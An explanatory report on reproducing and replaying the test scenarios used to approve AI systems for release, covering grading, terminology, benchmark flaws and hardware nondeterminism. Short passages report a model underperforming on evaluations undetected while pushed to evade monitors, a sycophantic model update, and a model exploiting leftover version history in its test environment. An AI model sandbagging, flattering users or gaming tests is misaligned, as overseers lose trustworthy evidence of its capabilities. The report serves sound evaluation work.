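# Reproducibility and Replayability of the Test Scenarios Used to Approve AI Systems for Release

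## Test scenarios as conditions for releasing an AI system

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests the system on a collection of scenarios. A scenario is a test case with a starting state, a task, the tools and other parties involved, and a rule for judging the result. An engineer who has changed one line of the system, an auditor checking the company's claim, or an investigator after an accident may later want to run the same test again. A result is reproducible if rerunning the test under the same conditions gives the same result within a stated tolerance. A scenario is replayable if the tester can restore everything outside the AI system that affects the result, or supply it from a record. Systems built on language models violate the assumption in conventional software testing that a given input leads to a predictable output, and many of them also act on outside services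 that change from day to day.

The candidate is the exact version of the system being considered for release. A release criterion is a stated test result that the candidate must reach before deployment. The release gate is the decision step that applies these criteria and approves, holds or rejects the candidate. A gate can be a meeting or a program. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that runs a bank of test questions on a marketing assistant and returns a verdict whenever developers merge new code. Rasa, which makes software for building conversational agents, tells release owners to set their criteria before they look at the candidate's results and to record any later change of threshold as a new decision.

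### An average score or a scenario that must pass

Many criteria are thresholds on an aggregate score. For instance, Maiorano's gate requires a pass rate of at least 95% on safety tests, so a candidate could fail any ten of 200 tests and still meet the requirement.

A required average lets a candidate fail some scenarios, which is tolerable for clumsy answers but not for some other failures. A criterion may therefore name a single scenario that the candidate must pass whatever its average. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, defends this kind of criterion because composite scores can end up "averaging away a non negotiable defect". In Bousetouane's proposed readiness index, one serious breach in the use of a tool keeps the final score below the level for release, however good the other results are. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends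 applying hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations before considering usefulness and cost. Mastra's agent-building toolkit provides both kinds of criterion ready-made. Its documentation page *Gates and verdicts* describes one type of check that must score a perfect 1.0 across all test items and another that only has to reach its threshold.

Chance affects a must-pass scenario much more than an aggregate pass rate. If one scenario out of 200 flips from pass to fail on a rerun, the aggregate moves by half a percentage point. The effect is larger in a small set, and Microsoft warns in its guidance on judging whether an agent is ready to deploy that with fewer than 30 cases, a single flip shifts the score by 3% or more. If the scenario that flips is one that must pass, the flip turns a release into a rejection. Developers tend to reserve must-pass scenarios for the failures they fear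 most, so the most serious criteria are also the most vulnerable to results that change between runs.

### How a model and an agent produce a run

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into token probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

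T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 62% and 38%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

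At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. When the software draws at random instead, it uses a random-looking series of numbers computed from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same series. In theory, greedy decoding or a fixed seed should make a model's output repeat exactly, but in practice neither guarantees it.

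An agent is a model run in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a database or a payment service. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit. The full record of the run is called the trace. Each result becomes part of what the model reads next, so a slight divergence at one decision can change the next tool call and spread through the rest of the run (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*).

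Testers often run agents inside a container, which isolates a program together with the files and libraries it needs and starts from the same saved image each time. A container holds fixed only what is inside it, so a live web service that the agent calls can change between two runs from identical images.

### A refund scenario and its parts

Suppose an online shop wants to release a customer service agent. In one test, an American customer asks for a refund on a coat. The price was €100, and the shop charged the customer's card $110. The shop's policy is to refund the euro price at the day's exchange rate, up to the amount the customer paid. The agent has to look up the order, get the rate from a currency service and issue the refund. A grader, here a small program, then adds up all refunds on that order in the payment ledger. The run passes if the total is above zero and no higher than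 $110.

A candidate that multiplies €100 by the day's rate, without comparing the result with the original charge, would refund $108 and pass on a day when a euro costs $1.08. On a day when a euro costs $1.12, the same candidate would refund $112 and fail.

The grader reads the ledger because an agent can report a refund it never made. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also sketches a refund test much like this one, with a cap on the amount in the refund call. Adding up the ledger is stricter, since two $60 refunds would each stay under a $110 cap but together exceed it.

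Published benchmarks work similarly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on airline and retail customer service, with a language model playing the customer, and grades each run by comparing the final database with the goal state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because this comparison determines whether a run succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion.

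The refund scenario has eight parts, and any of them can differ between one run and the next.

| Part | In the refund scenario | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The agent, with a particular version of its model | The model's supplier updates it under the same name |
| Prompt | The shop's instructions, including the refund policy | Someone rewords the policy |
| Agent software | The program that runs the loop and carries out tool calls | A new version retries a refund call that timed out |
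| Tools | Order lookup, currency service, refund function | The exchange rate moves |
| Environment | The order database, the ledger and the container | A refund from an earlier run is still in the ledger |
| Simulated user | A second model playing the customer | The customer leaves out the order number |
| Grader | The program that reads the ledger | A correction changes how it rounds cents |
| Decision rule | One run, which must pass | The shop now asks for five passes in five runs |

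What the candidate includes depends on what the developer is releasing. The shop is releasing a complete agent, so changing its prompt or agent software makes a new candidate. If a company releases only the model, the prompt and agent software are part of the test conditions. Zhu and colleagues argue that a score means little until the tester has stated what the candidate includes, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better result came from the model or from the software around it. The shop should still record the version of each piece separately, because a single product name would not show whether the prompt or the model had changed.

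Changes to the grader, tasks or agent software can affect a score more than the candidate model does. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, the model also gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier runs had left in the test environment.

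*Lost in Simulation* (2026) used τ-bench to examine customers simulated by language models and found them unreliable proxies for human users. A shop could therefore reproduce its simulated customer exactly and still learn little about how the agent treats real customers.

### Release decisions that rest on tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's procedure for models that might help cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Every model it covers goes through automated evaluations before deployment. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership,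 which decides. The framework is still in use. A companion document on OpenAI's legal duties, published in May, describes it as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI lists decisions under the framework among those that need accurate measurement, and warns that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities". The warning followed an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended to other developers. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests that rejected working solutions, and others had tests too thin to catch incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

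Test results also changed the timetable of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of internal evaluations, along with expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the framework's highest level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Further testing confirmed that the model had reached this level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

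Release tests can also approve a model that should have been held back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off. None of the tests used for the release decision measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, so repeating them exactly would not have revealed the problem.

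### When a failed task is the good news

The refund scenario tests whether the agent can reliably do something the shop wants, so a pass is reassuring. A pass is worrying in a test of dangerous capabilities, because the task is something the developer hopes the model cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has examples of both failure and success on such tests. In one biology test, the model had to predict how well altered virus shells would package their genetic contents. It scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, which counted as evidence that it had not reached the Critical level in biology. On ExploitBench, where the task is to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, it scored 100%, which was one of the reasons for tighter safeguards.

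A broken test therefore has different consequences in each case. If the currency service is down during the refund test, the agent fails and the shop loses some time finding out why. If a tool is down during a test of attack skills, the model also fails, but the failure looks like evidence of safety. In Anthropic's experience, a score of zero over many attempts usually indicates a broken task rather than an incapable agent, yet zero is the result developers hope for in a test of attack skills. A lenient grader makes the refund agent look better than it is, and in the capability test it raises an alarm too early.

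OpenAI tries to avoid falsely reassuring results by testing for dangerous capabilities with its most powerful settings and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, the Preparedness Framework treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also fail tests on purpose. When OpenAI set up adversarial conditions that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform on evaluations without detection.

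Repeated runs are also scored differently. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code on the target in any one of five attempts, because a single success shows that it can build a working attack. The refund agent fails if it refunds more than the customer paid in any one of five runs, even if the other four refunds are correct.

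## What it means to rerun a test: replay, re-execution and reproducible results

On a Tuesday when a euro costs $1.12, the shop's refund agent pays back $112 on a $110 charge and fails its test. The next day, an engineer wants to see the failure again. She can re-execute the scenario, which means running all of it again so that the model, the order database and the currency service compute new outputs. Or she can replay it, which means running it again with some or all outputs served from a record. In this case, a program would give the agent the exchange rate from Tuesday's trace instead of a live one. If the euro has fallen to $1.08 by Wednesday, re-execution will produce a correct refund and hide the fault, while replay can reproduce the failure.

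An engineer rerunning a test can choose how much of the recorded run to reuse. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent at each point where it calls a model, calls a tool or picks its next step. In full replay, each point returns its recorded output, and no model runs. In cut-point replay, the engineer runs some points live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

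Exact replay regenerates the original run byte for byte. This is easy when everything comes from the record. Chawla and Koul repeated their full replays 20 times with no differences. It is much harder when the model has to compute the same bytes again.

A scenario's replayability is a property of the test alone, because it depends only on what lies outside the candidate. The reproducibility of a result also depends on how consistently the candidate behaves.

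Developers and researchers do not agree on what counts as a replay. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses the word for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, including one with live tools, which is re-execution in the terms above. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recording tool whose "exact" replay mode reruns nothing and only reports whether a recording has the fixed environment and seeds an exact rerun would need. A developer who says a release test "replays" should therefore state which parts ran and which came from the recording.

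### Repeatable, reproducible and replicable

The terms for results are even more confused. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) describes a 2011 workshop on reproducible research where two consecutive speakers gave opposite definitions of "replicable" and "reproducible".

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most general definitions. In its international vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) uses "reproducibility" when conditions change, such as the place, operators and measuring systems. It uses "repeatability" when the procedure, operators, equipment and location stay the same over a short period. Most computing definitions use "reproducible" for a rerun with the original materials, which is closer to repeatability in metrology.

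ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other researchers have confirmed. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that ACM would swap its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. In the archived rules, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), reproducibility still has its old label, "different experimental setup", above a new definition that requires the same setup.

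| Vocabulary | Reproducible | Replicable |
|---|---|---|
| JCGM | Measurements agree across different places, operators and equipment | No definition |
| ACM until 2020 | An independent team gets the result with materials of its own | An independent team gets the result with the original materials |
| ACM since 2020 | An independent team gets the result with the original materials | An independent team gets the result with materials of its own |
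| National Academies | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Studies with new data give consistent answers to the same question |

The last row comes from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), and the definition of a reproducible result above follows that report. A reader trained in a measurement laboratory could still take "reproducible" to mean that a second laboratory got the same result with different equipment. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) avoids this misunderstanding by using the phrases "reproducibility under same conditions" and "reproducibility under varied conditions". JCGM likewise advises anyone who specifies a measurement to state which conditions change and which do not, and for a release test that list matters more than the choice of word.

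### The same text, the same verdict or the same score

A developer who calls a result reproducible may mean that the candidate produces identical text, that it gets the same verdict on every scenario, or that its aggregate score stays about the same. Identical text gets identical verdicts if the grader is stable, and identical verdicts produce identical scores. The reverse does not hold, because the score can stay the same while different scenarios pass and fail.

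In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran several models on school mathematics questions with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text. For Qwen3-8B, the wording of the responses changed on nearly half the questions, but average accuracy moved by only a tenth of a percentage point. About 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right. In a test of 200 questions, this is roughly three answers in each direction. These changes would not show up in a release gate that checks only average accuracy, but they would reverse the release decision if the gate required a correct answer to one of the three questions newly answered wrong.

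Verdicts on agents are less stable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Over five attempts, however, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would have both a pass and a failure.

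The chance of seeing a disagreement grows with the number of runs, so "the same verdict every time" is incomplete until the developer says how many times. Khatchadourian gives the arithmetic for a system that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The probability that k independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the system is the same in both cases.

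Repeated runs of a test can reach the same verdict through different behaviour. Khatchadourian had agents handle faulty financial records and compared their repeated runs. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. It decided all three times to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one run. A company that cares whether the alert is sent has to make the grader check for it, because comparing decisions will not reveal the difference.

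Which kind of sameness a developer needs depends on the question:

- To find the cause of one particular failure, an engineer needs the run to come out identically, at least up to the point where it went wrong.
- A scenario that the candidate must pass calls for the same verdict in a stated number of runs, whatever words the candidate uses.
- For a threshold on an average, the score has to vary by less than its distance from the threshold. A candidate that scores 95.5% against a requirement of 95% has not settled the matter if its score moves by 1.5 points between runs.

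Few release decisions need a rerun to produce identical text. Verma reserves that standard for debugging, audits and cases where later steps depend on the exact token sequence.

### Stable and unstable results on replayable and unreplayable tests

A scenario can be replayable without giving a stable result, or the reverse. The refund agent and a simple search task are examples of the two cases.

| | Stable verdict | Unstable verdict |
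|---|---|---|
| Replayable | The exchange rate comes from a record, and the agent always checks the original charge | The rate comes from a record, and the agent sometimes forgets to check |
| Not replayable | An agent looks up a long-settled fact on the live web and always gets it right | The rate is live, nobody records it, and the agent never checks |

An agent that doesn't always check the charge will pass some runs and fail others, even when the environment is identical each time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks in web-based business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On one task, the same model scored between 0.000 and 0.679 in three runs. Because the starting state was the same each time, the variation shows that the agent is unreliable at this task, and a better recording of the environment would not make the verdict more consistent.

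An agent that looks up a settled fact may answer an easy question correctly every time, even though the web pages it searches can change. Zhu and colleagues point out that BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, has no fixed collection of pages, so its results depend on the search service and the state of the web that day. The agent's result is reproducible if the stated conditions are the question and whatever the live web contains, but the claim is untestable if they include the contents of the pages, because nobody can restore those pages. This matters when the agent gives a wrong answer, because the tester cannot tell whether the agent or the web has changed. BrowseComp-Plus, a later version, removes that doubt by supplying a fixed set of documents.

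In the last combination, whether the agent passes depends on the current exchange rate. To fix this, the shop only has to record one rate. With the rate held at $1.12, the agent that never checks the charge fails every time, so the result is reproducible.

### Cases that strain the definitions

If a replay takes every output from the recording, a new version of the agent gets the old version's verdict. Chawla and Koul tested this on six small recorded failures. In one, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and a faulty tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Full replay failed the faulty code, the repaired code and a harmless rewording, because the repaired tool never ran. Cut-point replay, which ran the tool live on the recorded request, gave the right verdict on all six. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small deliberate changes to the repaired tools. The cut-point tests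 detected 51 and full replay detected none. None of the changes that the cut-point tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. The models in these tests were simulated and the same people wrote the failures and the tests, so the results show how the method works but give little evidence of how often it would catch faults in practice.

By the same reasoning, anything that has changed since the recording must run live instead of coming from the record. If the agent has a new model, the old model's recorded messages cannot stand in for the new one's. If only the grader has changed, the tester can keep the whole recorded run and grade it again. A changed agent may also make a tool call that the record does not cover, so the replay needs a rule for that case. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that stops with an error at the first event that differs from the record.

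*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replays exactly. The result is then fully reproducible, but a hundred such reruns still provide only one observation of the candidate. If an agent passes 70% of the time and a developer tries five seeds, the chance that at least one gives a pass is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The developer could publish that seed, and every reviewer who used it would see a pass, even though the agent would still fail 30% of the time for customers. A fixed seed helps with debugging, but a reviewer who wants to know how reliable the agent is needs new seeds.

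**Withdrawn models.** When a supplier retires a model, nobody outside the company can re-execute a test of it. A reviewer can still read the trace and grade the run again, but can't find out whether the run was typical. The National Academies recommend that researchers keep the intermediate and final outputs of steps that nobody can reproduce, and here those outputs are all that remains of the run. The scenario can remain replayable, because its definition excludes the candidate, and the developer can give it to the next model. The loss is greater if the withdrawn model played the customer or graded the run, because the scenario then no longer works the same way for any candidate.

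A human red team is a group of people who try to make a system misbehave. They improvise, react to the system's answers and remember what worked, so a second session is never a rerun of the first. A developer can save their messages and send them to the next candidate, which turns each successful attack into a scenario. This tests whether the old attack still works, but not whether a skilled person would now find another one. If the new candidate answers the opening message differently, the later messages may no longer make sense. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a proposal for European standards on testing general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) accept that reproducibility may not apply to every kind of evaluation, but ask evaluators to justify its absence carefully.

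### Why a release criterion should be rerunnable

The argument for rerunnable criteria has four premises:

1. When a candidate fails a criterion, its developer must be able to check whether a fix has removed the failure.
2. A reviewer who did not run the test must be able to confirm the result.
3. The developer must be able to compare the candidate with other versions.
4. Nobody can do these things unless the test can run again under the same conditions.

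If all four premises are true, a release criterion should rest only on tests that somebody can rerun. The first three are hard to dispute, at least for a company that repairs its products and is accountable to others. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is stronger for some purposes than for others.

Restoring a test's original conditions matters most when checking a fix. If the engineer repairs the refund agent and reruns the test on a day when the euro costs $1.08, the agent passes with or without the repair, so she has to restore the rate of $1.12. If the agent is also erratic, she needs enough runs to tell whether the repair worked or the agent passed by chance.

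Instead of rerunning the test, a reviewer can read the trace to check whether the grader applied its rule correctly and whether the refund reached the ledger. This is only a partial substitute, because the developer may have run the test ten times and submitted the best run, which the trace would not reveal. Paskov and colleagues argue that reproducibility increases confidence in evaluations that trigger regulatory decisions, particularly when several organisations must rely on the results.

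Premise 4 is too strong for comparing versions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning the current production system on the same cases with the same grader just before testing a new release, instead of relying on old results. Two versions tested on the live web during the same hour meet nearly the same conditions, even if nobody could restore those conditions later. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for environments that are "fixed, replayable, or otherwise matched". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is stricter and counts scores as comparable only if, among other things, the test environments replay deterministically. The stricter rule is necessary when the older version can no longer be run alongside the new one.

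As a strong default, a criterion should therefore use replayable scenarios and state how much the result may vary. A developer who relies on something else, such as a red-team session, should explain why. The candidate does not have to produce identical text each time. A serious failure should not be ignored because nobody can repeat it, since it still happened.

### Repeating the wrong answer

A test can also give the same wrong answer every time, and Khatchadourian points out that such answers agree perfectly. Repeating a test therefore cannot establish that it measures what its designers intend, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls construct validity.

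τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that compares the final database with a goal state, supplied a striking example. In some of its airline tasks the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks. Running a test several times normally exposes a lucky pass, because the luck runs out. The idle agent passes the same 38% however often the test runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same weakness in five of the 115 retail tasks. The shop could easily make this mistake with a customer who is not entitled to a refund. If the grader checks only that the ledger shows no payment, an agent that has crashed will pass.

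The fault may also lie in the simulated environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a task in MedAgentBench, a test built on clinical records, in which the agent submits an entry and receives confirmation that it went through, but no record changes. The grader scores the agent's message without checking the stored data, so it will reward an action that had no effect on every rerun.

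Language models used as graders can be both consistent and biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 21 models to choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose the answer in first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with themselves almost perfectly when they judged the same pairs again, with a reliability above 0.95, but their position bias put them 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split, respectively. Norman and colleagues conclude that a good grader needs this consistency but that consistency alone is not enough.

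A test can be rerunnable but unsound, as these examples show. Rerunning is still worthwhile because a test that others can run and inspect is easier to correct. The National Academies note that if code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs it will get the same wrong result, but may find the mistake by reading the code.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a τ-bench ranking by replaying an agent's recorded actions. The benchmark grades a run only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Many runs of one general-purpose agent ended without either, so they went ungraded, which hurt its ranking. The researchers replayed those actions in a fixed copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. On the 41 tasks they examined, the agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and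 its rival's published 13-point lead became a tie.

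## Why the same model gives different answers to the same input

The refund agent can still act differently after the order database and the exchange rate are restored, because its model can give different answers to exactly the same input. This happens partly by design and partly because of the way computers do arithmetic.

At a temperature above zero, two runs can diverge wherever more than one token is likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 73% and 27%, two runs pick the same one about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If an answer contains ten independent choices like this, the runs match on all ten less than 1% of the time.

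Developers often want this randomness. For example, a model can solve a maths problem several times and take a vote among its answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites large gains on maths benchmarks from this method.

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed makes the answer repeat only if the model computes the same probabilities in each run, and often it doesn't. For example, a fixed seed might produce the random number 0.7310 when the model is choosing a token. The model then picks the first candidate if that candidate's probability is 0.7311, but the second if it is 0.7309.

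*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured such shifts by running the same questions alongside other, randomly chosen ones. The shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible. They were about the same size in all four models tested. Fu and colleagues infer that some models look more stable than others because fewer of their tokens have mid-range probabilities or because their answers are shorter.

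### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. Many language models run in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between, so any result between them rounds to the nearer one. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027, which should come to 1.0043. The total depends on where the addition starts:

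- 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.
- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Then 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total. Longer sums can produce more distinct totals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

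A language model computes its token scores through many layers of long sums. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared these calculations layer by layer on different software. They found that small differences built up across the layers, with no single layer responsible, until a different token had the highest score.

A change of configuration can change which token greedy decoding picks only when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answering a question gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different configuration, the same model answering the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

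A single changed token can then alter the rest of the run. Suppose the refund agent has just received the exchange rate, and its two most likely next tokens are "check", which would begin a comparison with the original charge, and "issue", which would begin the refund. If their probabilities are nearly equal, a rounding difference can decide which one it picks. On a day when a euro costs $1.12, the agent refunds $110 in one run and passes, but refunds $112 in another and fails.

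### Why a busy server changes the answer

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. According to a common explanation, two runs can differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, which changes the rounding errors. Rounding alone would not make the runs differ, because adding the same numbers in the same order produces the same errors every time.

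Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is wrong for language models. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results every time. The calculations that produce token scores normally don't depend on the order in which parallel operations finish.

According to the article, the answers differ because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

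If the same set of requests arrived together again, the server would produce the same outputs. A user cannot arrange this, because the other requests come from other users. A shop that runs its release tests at night, when the server has little traffic, may therefore get different answers from its customers at noon, even at a temperature of zero.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader that checked his birthplace should have passed every answer.

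A model is batch-invariant if its output for a request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. The new kernel for matrix multiplication uses the same arrangement for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower.

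Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder to repair because long texts have to be split to run at a reasonable speed. A standard kernel splits the text into however many pieces will keep the cores busy, and might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The repaired kernel uses a fixed piece size instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

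With the repaired kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but they took longer to generate. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

### Twelve configurations and three number formats

An outside reviewer who reruns a developer's test may use different GPUs as well as a different batch size. To measure the effect of these differences, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). They ran the full set in BF16, in FP16 (another 16-bit format, which keeps more digits) and in FP32.

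The table shows how much accuracy varied across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

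The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A small difference has more chances to change a token in a long answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities in these models. The length of the first model's answers also had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16.

The large figures partly reflect the small number of problems. With 30 problems, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is a little under three answers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The wording of the answers was much less stable than the score. In BF16, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

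FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, even though the order of addition can still vary. This is why it also helps when the GPU changes. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of the batch completely, but a different GPU or software version may still give a different answer. FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

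A tester can also accept the variation and average scores over repeated runs. In BF16 at a temperature of 0.7, the first DeepSeek model's average AIME score varied between configurations by 1.7 points over 16 runs and by 0.4 points over 64 runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling with error bars when a tester has the resources, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

### Settings that change the text

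Even on one machine, the answer can depend on settings that few testers would think to record. Verma changed these settings one at a time in vLLM, a widely used inference engine (software that loads a model and generates its output).

One setting selects the attention backend, the library of kernels that computes attention. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 school maths questions, first with FlashAttention and then with FlashInfer, and the text changed on 52% of the questions. When Verma repeated the test without changing the backend, fewer than 1% of the answers differed, so the change of library caused nearly all of the difference. Switching libraries also changed the text on 39% of the questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Mistral-7B.

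In that first comparison, a 256-token limit cut many answers short, so the accuracy figures meant little. With a 512-token limit, the text differed on 55% of the questions, and accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. That gap is about six questions in a single test, too little to show that FlashInfer is better. But the gap could still decide whether a candidate reaches a 92% threshold.

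Prefix caching also changed the wording of 30% to 52% of answers in the same three models. Pape and colleagues explain that reusing earlier computation splits the processing of a prompt into pieces, which changes the order in which numbers are added. When someone repeats a test, the first run can fill the cache and the second can read from it, so two runs with identical settings may follow different calculations unless the tester clears the cache or turns it off. Turning it off can make testing much slower. In one of Verma's experiments, where 40 queries shared a long opening text, caching made each query five to eight times faster.

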